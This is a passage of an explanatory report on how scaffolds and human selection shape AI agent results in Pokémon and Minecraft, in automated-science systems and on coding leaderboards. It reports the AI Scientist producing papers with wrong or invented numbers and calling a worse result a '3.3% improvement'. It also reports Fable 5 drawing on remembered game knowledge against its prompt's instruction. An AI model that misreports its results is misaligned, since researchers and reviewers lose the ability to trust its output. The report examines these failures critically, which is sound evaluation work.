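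| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Coordinates, with colours for tiles the player can and can't walk on | Grid |
| Map | Current screen only | Text map of everywhere explored so far |
| Finding a route | Tool that walks to a chosen tile on the screen | Second copy of Gemini that plans routes across whole areas |
| Puzzles | No special helper | Copy of Gemini prompted to solve boulder puzzles |
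| Memory | Summaries and stored notes | Summary about every 100 actions |
| Criticism | Copy of Claude that helps maintain the notes | Copy of Gemini that comments every 25 turns |
| Developer's changes | Mostly before and between runs | Throughout the first run |

Zhang used Gemini's first run to develop the scaffold, changing it whenever the model had trouble. This run took 813 hours, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Zhang then started again with the scaffold held fixed, and Gemini finished in 406.5 hours. The second run also used a newer version of the model, so the scaffold may not be the only reason the time halved. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes the Gemini completions as the product of repeated human refinement.

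Claude, meanwhile, had taken about 35,000 actions to get near the third gym. It later kept getting lost in a cave called Mt. Moon, and more than 100 times it dug its way back to the entrance and tried again. A map of the cave might have helped a lot. Nobody ran Claude to the end with Gemini's scaffold, or Gemini with Claude's, so the 406.5 hours can't show which model was better. For that reason, Zhang asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark.

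### Did the aids only make up for poor vision and memory?

Zhang didn't think the text map was cheating. People build a mental map as they play, and language models couldn't, so in his view the map compensated for a limitation. This defence is more convincing for some of the aids than for others.

The models could barely see. *Research Notes* found that Claude, Gemini and o3 usually walked to the bed or a plant in the opening room, confidently mistaking it for the staircase. Without coloured tiles, they spent a long time trying to walk through walls. But Gemini also received text from the game's memory, which practically replaced its vision. When Zhang removed the screenshots completely during one part of the game, Gemini played about as well as before.

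Such text can also reveal things a human player wouldn't see. Rock Tunnel is a dark cave that human players normally light with a move called Flash. A commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026) points out that Claude didn't need Flash, because its scaffold marked the walkable tiles even in the dark.

The map is easier to defend. *Research Notes* describes several attempts to make models draw their own maps, which were often nonsense, with inconsistent coordinates and wrong directions. Zhang's map showed only places Gemini had already explored, like a map a player might draw on paper, and Gemini still had to decide where to go next.

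The route planner is a different kind of help, because someone with perfect eyesight and memory can still get lost in a maze. Zhang's prompt suggested simulating a method such as breadth-first search, which checks every position one step away, then every position two steps away, and so on. Gemini carried out the search in its own reasoning, without running code, and found routes of up to 150 actions. Zhang supplied a method that Gemini could already carry out but tended not to use. In *Research Notes*, advice to use "depth-first search" also helped Claude in a forest maze, though Claude lost confidence just before the exit.

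The boulder helper fits Zhang's defence least well. He added it for a cave near the end of the game, where the player has to push boulders onto switches. Gemini could occasionally solve these puzzles without the helper, so it mainly made an existing ability more reliable. But Zhang knew which puzzles were coming, and such a helper would be useless in most other games.

The summaries and the critic would suit almost any long task. The critic suggested what to do next, but its suggestions came from Gemini's own training data and were often wrong. Zhang admitted to giving away part of a solution in only one case, when he told Gemini to talk to a particular character twice to get a key. He said he did this because of a bug in the game.

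### What happened when models shared a scaffold?

*Research Notes* roughly compares Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 when given nearly identical help. Aids were added one at a time to see what changed.

- Written coordinates helped Claude use the tool for walking to a tile.
- Labels for places it had visited stopped it from forgetting where the Pokémon Center was. An occasional wrong label could distract it for hundreds of actions.
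- Colouring the tiles it had already visited had little effect.
- A line of text giving the current location was surprisingly important. Without it, models would imagine that they were in another city. Even with it, they sometimes argued that the game must be mistaken.
- A second copy of the model, prompted to notice when the player was stuck, helped more often than it hurt.

With this scaffold, Gemini no longer had a clear lead over Claude. Gemini's vision was slightly better, but Claude was quicker to drop a mistaken assumption. o3 produced some of the most impressive play, but it also spent about 800 actions treating something else as a Pokémon Center. These are one person's observations of short, expensive runs (about $30 for 2,000 steps), so they can't establish a ranking, but they suggest that much of the gap between the two streams came from the scaffolds.

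*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) tries more systematically to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. It describes each system by its model and five other features: what it sees, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets and any extra training. In the test, a system must reach and beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald, a later game, and the clock keeps running while the model chooses its next action.

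Without a scaffold, leading models made essentially no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. General coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex did better at first but lost track of their progress. The researchers' own scaffold has a conventional route-finding program, a route plan, and separate helpers for battles, gym puzzles and checking objectives. With it, Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average person took 1 hour 22 minutes.

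The choice of model still mattered a great deal when the help was the same, but the clock never stopped, so models that responded faster also had an advantage. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro but used more actions. The coding agents' failure is harder to interpret because they differed from the specialized scaffold in several ways.

The challenge was also a competition, and only 6 of the 22 teams that entered this part completed the route. The winning team used a language model to divide the game into subgoals and write a script for each one. The team then trained a small neural network to imitate the scripts and improved it by reinforcement learning. This network, rather than the language model, chose the moves, and it finished in 40 minutes, less than half the time of the best entry in which a language model chose them.

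### Taking the aids away

Hershey's team didn't give Claude a map like the one Gemini had, and Claude didn't finish Pokémon Red until May 2026. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* follows three versions of the model through the later parts of the game. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building, mainly because it kept ignoring a key on the floor. It needed another 112,000 steps to get through a mansion with switches and barriers. Opus 4.6 reached the final cave in about 30,000 steps in total but was stuck there for months because it couldn't recognize the switches it had to cover with boulders. Opus 4.7 recognized them and finished the game.

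By then Hershey had removed the critic, some hints about the graphics and much of the general advice from the scaffold. For Opus 4.7 he added a tool to zoom in on the screen and another to save pictures for later. Claude could also press more buttons in one step, so its step counts aren't comparable with earlier ones. Better vision in the model was probably decisive, because Opus 4.7 could see the boulder switches without the zoom tool, although that tool seems to have been added to help with them. Claude was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches a creature to dig, because otherwise it could have escaped from the cave and undone its progress.

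Zhang gradually weakened Gemini's scaffold as well. Around March 2026, Gemini finished Blue without the text map, the ready-made helpers or the data on walkable tiles. It could still write Python programs to find routes, a job Zhang had previously done.

Then two models finished FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, with even less help. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) says Fable 5 used "a minimal, vision-only harness", with raw screenshots and no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol also beat FireRed with a vision-only harness, on a public stream. Neither company describes the prompt or how the model kept track of its progress. Both models must still have had some form of memory, because a whole playthrough is far too long for one context window.

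Hu tested Anthropic's claim with a new scaffold of about 800 lines of code. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns it summarized the recent history. The prompt contained about 350 words of advice on playing carefully, such as trying something else after several failures, but no directions through the game. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. Hu stopped soon afterwards, so the run supports Anthropic's claim only for the opening part of the game. The result is still a big change from the PokéAgent experiments, where models needed a specialized scaffold to get that far in a similar game.

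Training data supplied some of the missing help. Hu's prompt included an instruction not to rely on memory of Pokémon, but on turn 78 Fable 5 wrote that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" and deliver it to Professor Oak. The game didn't mention the parcel until turn 219. Gemini and earlier versions of Claude also used remembered facts, such as where to leave a particular city. Fable 5 still had to find its way around each screen, but it had already learned the plot from its training data.

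For comparison, Hu ran the same model and scaffold on Pokémon Crystal, another game in the series, and the model failed to get past an early road in 763 turns. Hu thinks the model remembered Crystal less precisely. That's plausible, but Crystal is very well documented online and has cruder graphics than FireRed, so vision could explain some of the difference. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026) reports that Fable 5 later did even better on a game with graphics like FireRed's. Hu proposes testing the model on an altered map that no guide describes, which would separate the effects of memory and vision.

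Even in well-known games, the best models are still slow. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 needed about 160,000 frames of game time to win the first badge in Pokémon Blue, roughly four times the human record. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 283,000 frames and Grok 4.6 about 477,000. Kimi K3 got stuck near the start.

### Voyager's programming interface

In Minecraft, which has no plot, players gather materials from a world made of blocks and craft them into tools that give access to better materials. For example, a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, a stone pickaxe to mine the iron, and so on back to punching a tree for wood.

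The agent Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to play Minecraft without any images. The scaffold gave the model a text description of its health, its possessions and the blocks and animals nearby, and GPT-4 wrote JavaScript programs to control the character. These programs could call functions for mining, crafting and fighting. With a call such as mineBlock(bot, "stone", 3), existing software found the nearest stone, worked out a route, moved the character there and made it dig. A person would need hundreds of key presses and mouse movements to do the same.

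Voyager worked in a loop.

1. A *curriculum prompt* asked GPT-4 to choose the next task. It gave the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible, and asked for something that wasn't too hard for the character's current situation.
2. GPT-4 wrote a program for the task, and the scaffold ran it in the game.
3. The scaffold returned any error messages and reports from the game. Another call to GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete and, if it wasn't, suggested what to change. GPT-4 could try up to four times before moving on.
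4. Voyager saved each successful program in a *skill library* with a short description. It retrieved relevant programs for later tasks, and new programs could call old ones.

Voyager obtained 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the best rival agent. Wang and colleagues then removed or replaced its parts. Choosing tasks at random reduced the number of items by 93%, and removing the check on whether a task was complete reduced it by 73%. Without the skill library, progress levelled off in the later stages. Using the weaker GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 to write programs cut the number of items to less than a fifth.

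The curriculum result is good evidence that the model contributed, because Voyager did better with tasks chosen by GPT-4 than with a list the researchers had written by hand. GPT-4 had already learned from its training data that wood comes before stone and stone before iron. But none of the experiments tested Voyager without its programming interface. The interface wasn't enough by itself, since rival agents based on GPT-4 did much worse in the same environment, but it spared every agent from having to recognize a tree, walk to it and aim at the trunk. Voyager is therefore evidence that GPT-4 could plan and write code for Minecraft, but not that it could play the game as people do.

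### Learning to find diamonds from pixels

DreamerV3 learned the skills that Voyager's interface supplied. It isn't a language model and had never read about Minecraft. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) explains that it learns to predict how the game will respond to its actions, then practises on imagined sequences of events. It started with random actions and learned to collect diamonds from small images and a list of its possessions, without seeing any human play. The researchers used the same algorithm and settings for more than 150 other tasks, so very little of the design was specific to Minecraft.

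The researchers who trained DreamerV3 still made the task easier. In each game, they rewarded it the first time it obtained each of twelve items on the way to a diamond, such as a log, a furnace and an iron pickaxe. They therefore broke the problem into steps for it, though through the reward instead of a prompt. They also made blocks break faster than usual and let the agent craft an item with a single action, so it didn't have to drag materials around a menu.

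Its successor, Dreamer 4, used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It practised only inside its own learned simulation and first played the real game when the researchers tested it. It found a diamond in fewer than 1% of its attempts, and an attempt could require more than 20,000 actions. Dreamer 4 had no functions for mining or crafting, but the recordings showed it how people do both.

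## Who does the science in an automated scientist?

Several AI systems can now carry out most steps of a research project, from proposing a hypothesis to writing up the results. In the best-known examples, however, people chose the topic, designed the procedure and decided which results to publish. Readers can easily overlook that last decision, because a paper looks the same whether it was a system's first attempt or the best of a hundred.

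### One project, from template to review

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) introduced a pipeline from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that writes complete machine-learning papers for less than $15 each. One of these papers, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", is about diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data such as images.

1. *Template.* Before the run, the researchers supplied working code that trained a small diffusion model to reproduce four patterns of dots, including a dinosaur, and measured how closely the results matched the originals. They also supplied one or two sample ideas and a blank paper with section headings.
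2. *Idea generation.* Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed experiments that could start from this code, with a plan for each and scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. In the sixth round, it suggested splitting the network into one branch for the overall shape and another for fine detail, with a learned weight to balance them.
3. *Novelty check.* The model searched a database of papers, for up to ten rounds, and judged whether anyone had already published the idea.
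4. *Experiments.* Through a coding assistant called Aider, the model edited the template and ran up to five experiments. If the code crashed, it could try up to four times to fix it.
5. *Write-up.* The model turned its notes and plots into a paper, section by section, and searched for references.
6. *Review.* A further set of prompts, based on a major conference's guidelines, produced scores and a list of weaknesses.

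The new design reduced the error on the dinosaur by 12.8%. On another pattern the error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper called a "3.3% improvement". The researchers also found a mistake in the code for the detail branch and suspected that the method worked for a different reason from the one given in the paper. They compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea but may not understand why it succeeds.

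The template had already set the subject, the data, the starting method and the measure of success. The model had more left to do than BACON did with its two columns of numbers, since nobody had told it to try two branches. But its task was to improve a small program that already worked, and every run produced a number that showed whether it had.

The choice of model still made a big difference. With the same template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 37 papers from 51 ideas, and the automated reviewer gave them an average score of 2.97, where 5 is a borderline acceptance. Llama 3.1 405B completed 20, with an average of 1.3. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found that newer models produced better papers, comparing models released from 2023 to 2025. The automated reviewer scored those papers too, so the result depends on how well it judges papers.

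### An outside test of the first version

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tried the pipeline on a topic of their own, recommender systems that use less energy. They first had to write a template, which took about 15 hours, though they had assumed that a prompt would be enough. Including time for sample ideas and checking results, they spent 25 hours to produce seven papers, not counting installation.

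The system attempted 12 ideas, two of which Beel and colleagues had supplied as samples. Five failed because of coding errors. The rest produced seven papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was supposed to compare four values of a setting, but the code left the setting at 2 throughout.

The novelty check labelled all 12 ideas as new, including the well-known training technique of micro-batching and both sample ideas, which the evaluators knew were not new. One of the papers didn't cite existing work whose method had exactly the same name, although that work was in the database. Beel and colleagues blame the check's reliance on matching keywords. If a system can't distinguish new results from known ones, an expert has to do so before anyone can announce a result.

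This small test used one topic, one dataset, a template written by an undergraduate, and GPT-4o, which is now a very old model. The problem with novelty checks seems to be wider, though. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that 38% of them report some kind of novelty check, but none reports independent evidence that the check is reliable.

### What did version 2 remove?

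*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the code template. The model starts from a broad theme, writes something like a short grant proposal, and writes its own code. The new version runs several experiments in parallel instead of one after another, and organizes them as a tree. It marks a branch as faulty if the code crashes or if a model that can read images flags the plots as unclear. It then repairs some of the faulty branches and extends the most promising of the others.

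The developers divided this search into four fixed stages: get a simple version working, tune its settings, run the main experiments, and remove components to see which ones mattered. They also wrote rules for when to move to the next stage. For example, the code must run successfully on at least two datasets before the second stage ends. The prompts include a lot of practical advice about processors, file formats and plots.

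The human contribution therefore moved from a template for one topic to a procedure for machine-learning research in general. The same four stages suit thousands of possible projects and contain no hint about their results, but they would be of little use to a historian, or to a chemist without an automated laboratory.

### How 161 ideas became one accepted paper

The team tested version 2 at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", covered negative results and unexpected failures. The system generated ideas from this theme, and people chose one idea, one experimental attempt and one write-up for each of three submissions.

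| Submission | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

(In 2025, Yamada and colleagues had described two batches of about twenty ideas each. The numbers in the table are later and more detailed.)

The team looked for ideas that suited the workshop, code that ran and tested what it was meant to, and papers without formatting errors. Yamada and colleagues say they also judged the write-ups on coherence and scientific quality. For the third submission, people first found some real-world datasets, then picked an idea that suited the one on pests. Nobody edited the code, results or text of the chosen papers.

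The first paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 from reviewers who knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. It ranked in about the top 45% of submissions to a workshop that accepted 70%. The other two papers didn't score high enough to be accepted. The first paper reported that a method meant to help networks combine familiar elements in new ways hadn't worked. The team found that about 57% of its test data overlapped with the training data, a serious flaw in a study of how networks handle new combinations.

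The organizers said they would very likely have accepted the paper, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, because they didn't want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on rules for it. In March 2026, *Nature* published the human team's article about both versions of the system. UBC's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), a university announcement, said that the AI scientist could do a project from beginning to end "without the assistance of humans". This fairly describes a single run, but people chose between the runs.

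### What can one good paper show?

Suppose a system writes 100 papers, of which 5 are good, and an expert submits one of the 5. Reviewers see a good paper, as they would if 50 of the 100 had been good, or only 1. Their judgment shows that the system can produce a good paper, but not how often it does.

If each paper has a probability p of being good, and the papers are independent, the chance that at least one of n papers is good is

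1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each paper has a 5% chance of success (p = 0.05), 14 papers give a better than even chance of at least one success, and 45 give a 90% chance. At $15 each, 45 papers cost $675. A team can therefore make up for a low success rate cheaply, provided that someone can recognize the good paper.

An automated reviewer might do that job instead. When tested on recent conference papers, the AI Scientist's reviewer accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of the papers the conference had accepted. With those error rates, it would keep about 4 of the 5 good papers and 49 of the 95 bad ones, so a random choice from the papers it kept would be good only 8% of the time. For human reviewers, using error rates from a study in which two committees judged the same submissions, the figure would be 13%. Choosing the highest-scoring paper should work better than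 choosing at random, but an expert who reliably finds one of the five good papers is contributing a lot.

In programming contests, a scaffold can check candidate programs by running them on the example tests. Human judgement matters more in automated science because no such test can show whether a paper is interesting or its explanation is right.

### Don't human laboratories select too?

Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who reviews the work of many students and decides what is ready to submit. They also point out that the successful paper would have existed without any selection, alongside many worse ones. Both points are fair, since human researchers abandon most of their ideas and rarely publish the failures, yet still get credit for what succeeds.

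However, the professor usually appears as an author, partly because choosing good problems and spotting good results are scientific skills. The comparison is a reason to credit the people who selected the papers as well as the system. The intended use of the result also matters. A company that needs one new drug may not care how many bad suggestions came with it, but anyone who plans to run a system unsupervised needs to know how often its suggestions are bad.

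Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it could do so. They suggest they could have avoided selecting papers by sending every one to peer review, but that would have passed the job to reviewers, who are already overloaded. Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, another leading conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026), a paper on automating physics research.

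Better disclosure would settle most of this. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends judging systems partly by "how much human scientific work remains hidden in the result". A team could report how many ideas, runs and papers the system produced, who chose among them and by what criteria, and how many hours people spent on templates and prompts. Beel and colleagues want logs that include abandoned runs, which an AI system can record automatically. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) gives a rough count for a different system, which generated about ten ideas for each starting paper. Human reviewers removed some, others failed to beat the existing method, and one succeeded.

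The AI Scientist's developers reported 37 write-ups, but outside reviewers graded only three. These counts alone don't show how good the papers rejected by the team were. The most direct test would be for experts to grade a random sample of the others without knowing which ones the team had chosen.

### Who did what in three biomedical systems?

Google's AI co-scientist (now Co-Scientist), Robin from the nonprofit FutureHouse and Kosmos from the company Edison Scientific all work on questions that need real experimental data, but they divide the work with people differently.

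| | Co-Scientist | Robin | Kosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Scientists | Scientists named a disease, and Robin chose a mechanism to target | Scientists, who also supplied a dataset |
| Fixing the stages | Developers | Developers | Developers fixed the cycle, and Kosmos chose tasks within it |
| Laboratory work | Scientists | Scientists | Scientists, before the run |
| Choosing what to pursue or announce | Experts chose from ranked lists | Researchers, starting from Robin's ranking | Researchers highlighted seven findings |

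*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of Gemini-based agents that propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. In one test, the system looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Experts chose five of its top 30 candidates to test, and three inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Nobody tested the other 25, so the success rate of three in five reflects the experts' choices as well as the system's.

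Gottweis and colleagues then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence of working against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, worked. It was 18 times as potent against one type of leukaemia cell as against a control line of non-leukaemia cells. But two other types of leukaemia cell were less sensitive to it than the control cells, so it is far from being a treatment.

In another test, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but hadn't published it, so the system couldn't have read it. After two days, its top hypothesis matched their answer, which is good evidence that it can form a correct hypothesis. But the researchers already knew that the question had an interesting answer when they chose it, and finding such a question is often a large part of the work.

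Robin made more of the choices itself. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which causes blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed treating the disease by helping retinal cells clear away debris, suggested a laboratory test and ranked 30 drugs. The researchers tested the top five, but replaced the particles Robin had suggested with ones that were easier to get. Robin analysed the results and proposed more drugs, including ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

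Robin calculated that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, but a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Both results support the drug, though they differ greatly in size. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Robin's data analysis depends heavily on prompts written by experts. Scientists also decide when a candidate is good enough to stop the search.

Kosmos analyses datasets but does no laboratory work. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code. In one case, scientists had cooled mice and measured the chemicals in their brains, then asked Kosmos which changes might explain why cooling protects the brain. Kosmos identified the same chemical process as the scientists' own unpublished analysis, but it relied on data from the experiment they had designed.

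Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked experts to check 102 statements from three reports. The experts judged 79.4% of them accurate.

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |

Kosmos was least reliable at interpretation, which discoveries usually depend on. If a finding depended on one statement of each of the three types, and errors were independent, all three statements would be right only 41% of the time. Mitchener and colleagues highlight seven discoveries, three that reproduced existing findings and four that were new contributions. An expert in the field corroborated each one, so they are much more trustworthy than a typical page of a Kosmos report.

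### Research with a more general agent

All these systems follow research steps that their developers designed. SAGE, a newer system of the same kind, considers several possible causes when an experiment fails. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that SAGE scored 52.0 on twelve topics, compared with 48.2 for version 2 of the AI Scientist. A single AI judge gave the scores, so the gap may not mean much.

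NVIDIA's AVO, the agent that completed the public ARC-AGI-3 games, comes closer to a general-purpose scaffold. People chose its original goal of faster GPU kernels, but experts didn't have to pick the best kernel because a computer could time every one. Computer-checked proofs, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, have the same advantage, though OpenAI hasn't shown how general its scaffold was. When a machine can check the answers, failed attempts use up computing time instead of experts' time.

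An automated scientist can't check whether its question was worth asking. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* argues that ideas chosen by AI agents rarely hold up once someone carries them out, and that automated research works best on well-defined questions from experts in the field. The AI Scientist's workshop test can't settle this, because people picked three of the 161 ideas before the system ran full experiments on any of them. Running full experiments on a random sample of the other ideas would be a good way to find out.

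## How much of an agent's score belongs to its scaffold?

When researchers run the same models in several scaffolds, they can calculate how much of the difference in scores is associated with the model and how much with the scaffold. In public results for coding agents, most of the difference seems to be associated with the model, but the split depends heavily on which models and scaffolds researchers compare. A scaffold that adds a lot of points also doesn't necessarily contain much of its designers' knowledge of the task.

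### Splitting a score into parts

Suppose a weak model and a strong model attempt the same tasks in a general scaffold and in a bespoke one. These invented scores are the percentage of tasks solved.

| | General scaffold | Bespoke scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Strong model | 70 | 75 | 72.5 |
| Average | 45 | 67.5 | 56.25 |

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, use a standard statistical method to split up tables like this one. It treats each score as a sum:

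score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction.

- The *model effect* is the model's average minus the overall average. It is 72.5 − 56.25 = 16.25 for the strong model and −16.25 for the weak one.
- The *scaffold effect* is the same calculation for the columns, which gives 11.25 for the bespoke scaffold and −11.25 for the general one.
- The *interaction* is whatever is left. Adding the effects predicts 56.25 + 16.25 + 11.25 = 83.75 for the strong model in the bespoke scaffold. It scored 75, so the interaction is −8.75. In the other three cells it is also 8.75 or −8.75.

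Squaring the three numbers stops the pluses and minuses from cancelling out, and gives 264.1, 126.6 and 76.6. The model therefore accounts for about 57% of the variance in the scores, the scaffold for 27% and the interaction for 16%. (If each pair runs several times, the variation between runs is a fourth part.)

The custom scaffold added 40 points to the weak model's score but only 5 to the strong model's, so the 27% average doesn't describe either model well.

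The method also needs all four scores. Suppose a leaderboard lists only the weak model's score of 60 in the bespoke scaffold and the strong model's 70 in the general one. The strong model seems to be 10 points better, but its advantage is 50 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. Statisticians call a design *crossed* when each model is tested in several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models.

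### What did the coding leaderboards show?

Most leaderboards are barely crossed, because teams usually submit one or two models in a scaffold of their own. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The analysis works like the one above, but on the log-odds of solving a task (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure):

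log-odds = model ability + scaffold ability + pair ability − task difficulty.

The pair term covers anything peculiar to one combination of model and scaffold, including luck. Across all 166 runs, 53% of the variance in ability was attributed to the model, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the pair. However, 93 of the 111 models ran in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. When a model and a scaffold appear only together, their results don't show how much each contributed, so the split depends mostly on the statistical method's assumptions.

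Bulut therefore removed the runs whose model or scaffold had only one partner, and repeated this until no such runs remained. In the remaining 35 runs, of 10 models in 10 scaffolds, the model's share rose to 81% and the scaffold's fell to 14%, with 5% for the pair. With so few runs, these shares are very uncertain. The 95% intervals are 54–93% for the model, 2–39% for the scaffold and 2–14% for the pair.

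A second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, gave more precise results. It consists of 89 tasks done by typing commands, and its leaderboard covers the possible combinations of model and scaffold much better. In 143 runs, the model's share was 88% (82% to 93%), the scaffold's was 8% (4% to 14%), and the share for the particular combination of the two was 4% (2% to 6%).

These percentages understate the importance of scaffolds because they are based on variance, which squares differences. On Terminal-Bench, the model's variance was 11 times the scaffold's, but a typical difference between two models was only about 3.3 times a typical difference between two scaffolds. Scores can also depend heavily on which scaffold is paired with which model. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent from the company EPAM solved 53% of the issues with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best result for that model in the crossed runs.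 With GPT-4o, it solved 26%, while two other scaffolds solved 38% or 39%.

Bulut's results also reflect the teams' choices of which models to put in which scaffolds, so they don't come from controlled experiments. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026. Models improved enormously over that period, and such large differences between them will account for a large share of the variance.

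### Why do some studies find much larger effects?

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard that tests models on nine benchmarks, some with both a specialized scaffold and a general one. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the specialized scaffold and 34% with the general one. For o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites these gaps as evidence that the scaffold often matters more than the model. Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variance than models did on this leaderboard, after accounting for price and benchmark.

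The scaffold's share of the score depends heavily on the *baseline*, the scaffold that the others are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues point out that their results are relative to the leaderboard's own general scaffold, and that the others would look amazing next to one without tools. Suppose the general scaffold in the invented table were replaced with one that has no tools, in which the weak model scores 5 and the strong model 10. The scaffold's share would rise from 27% to 97%, although the models and the bespoke scaffold would be the same.

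A scaffold can also be a poor baseline because of how researchers connect it to a benchmark. According to *Doc2Harness* (2026), the choice of scaffold changed scores on Claw-SWE-Bench by 27.4 points, almost as much as the 29.4 points for the choice of model. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) points out that one of the scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

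Sometimes the gap between two scaffolds' scores comes from the grading. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's airline customer-service test, the general scaffold scored 13 points lower than a specialized one. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the grading software ran only when a conversation ended in certain ways. It graded 98% of the specialized scaffold's conversations and 51% of the general one's, and the ungraded conversations counted as failures. When Liu graded the missing conversations by the same rules, the two scaffolds tied.

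In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a controlled study, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The largest gap was on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple loop and 84% in a scaffold with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles. These scores exclude attempts that failed because of errors at the model's provider. Counting those attempts as wrong answers reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. The simple loop also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the planning and reviewing roles may not explain the whole difference.

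### Do better models need less help?

The strong model in the invented table gained little from the bespoke scaffold, and some real results look similar. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. Nine of the models scored between 5.0 and 9.5 points higher in their best scaffold than in their worst. The gap was 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B, which had the lowest average score. Models with higher averages generally varied less across scaffolds.

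GAIA is a partial exception. On the easier questions, the scaffold mattered less for the stronger Claude models, as Starace had predicted, but on the harder ones it mattered most for Opus, the strongest of the three. A stronger model may need less help with easy tasks, but it may also be better at using a plan or a review on hard ones.

The scaffold's measured share of the score also depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench tasks, and the average variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times that between models. They chose the models for their similar scores on a coding leaderboard, which kept the variance between models small. Their simplest scaffold couldn't retry after an error or compress a long history, which increased the variance between scaffolds.

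This was a fair test of the claim, which was about comparing leading models on long tasks. Someone choosing between three almost equally good models may gain more by improving the scaffold than by picking the best model. But the result doesn't show that scaffolds generally matter 7.8 times as much as models.

*How good is your harness?* is harder to reconcile with Bulut, because it also uses Terminal-Bench 2.0. It concludes that picking the best scaffold improves scores about as much as picking the best model. The two analyses may partly answer different questions, since one outstanding scaffold can raise scores a lot even if most others perform similarly. The highest of many scores also tends to be inflated by luck.

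### Would the difference survive a second run?

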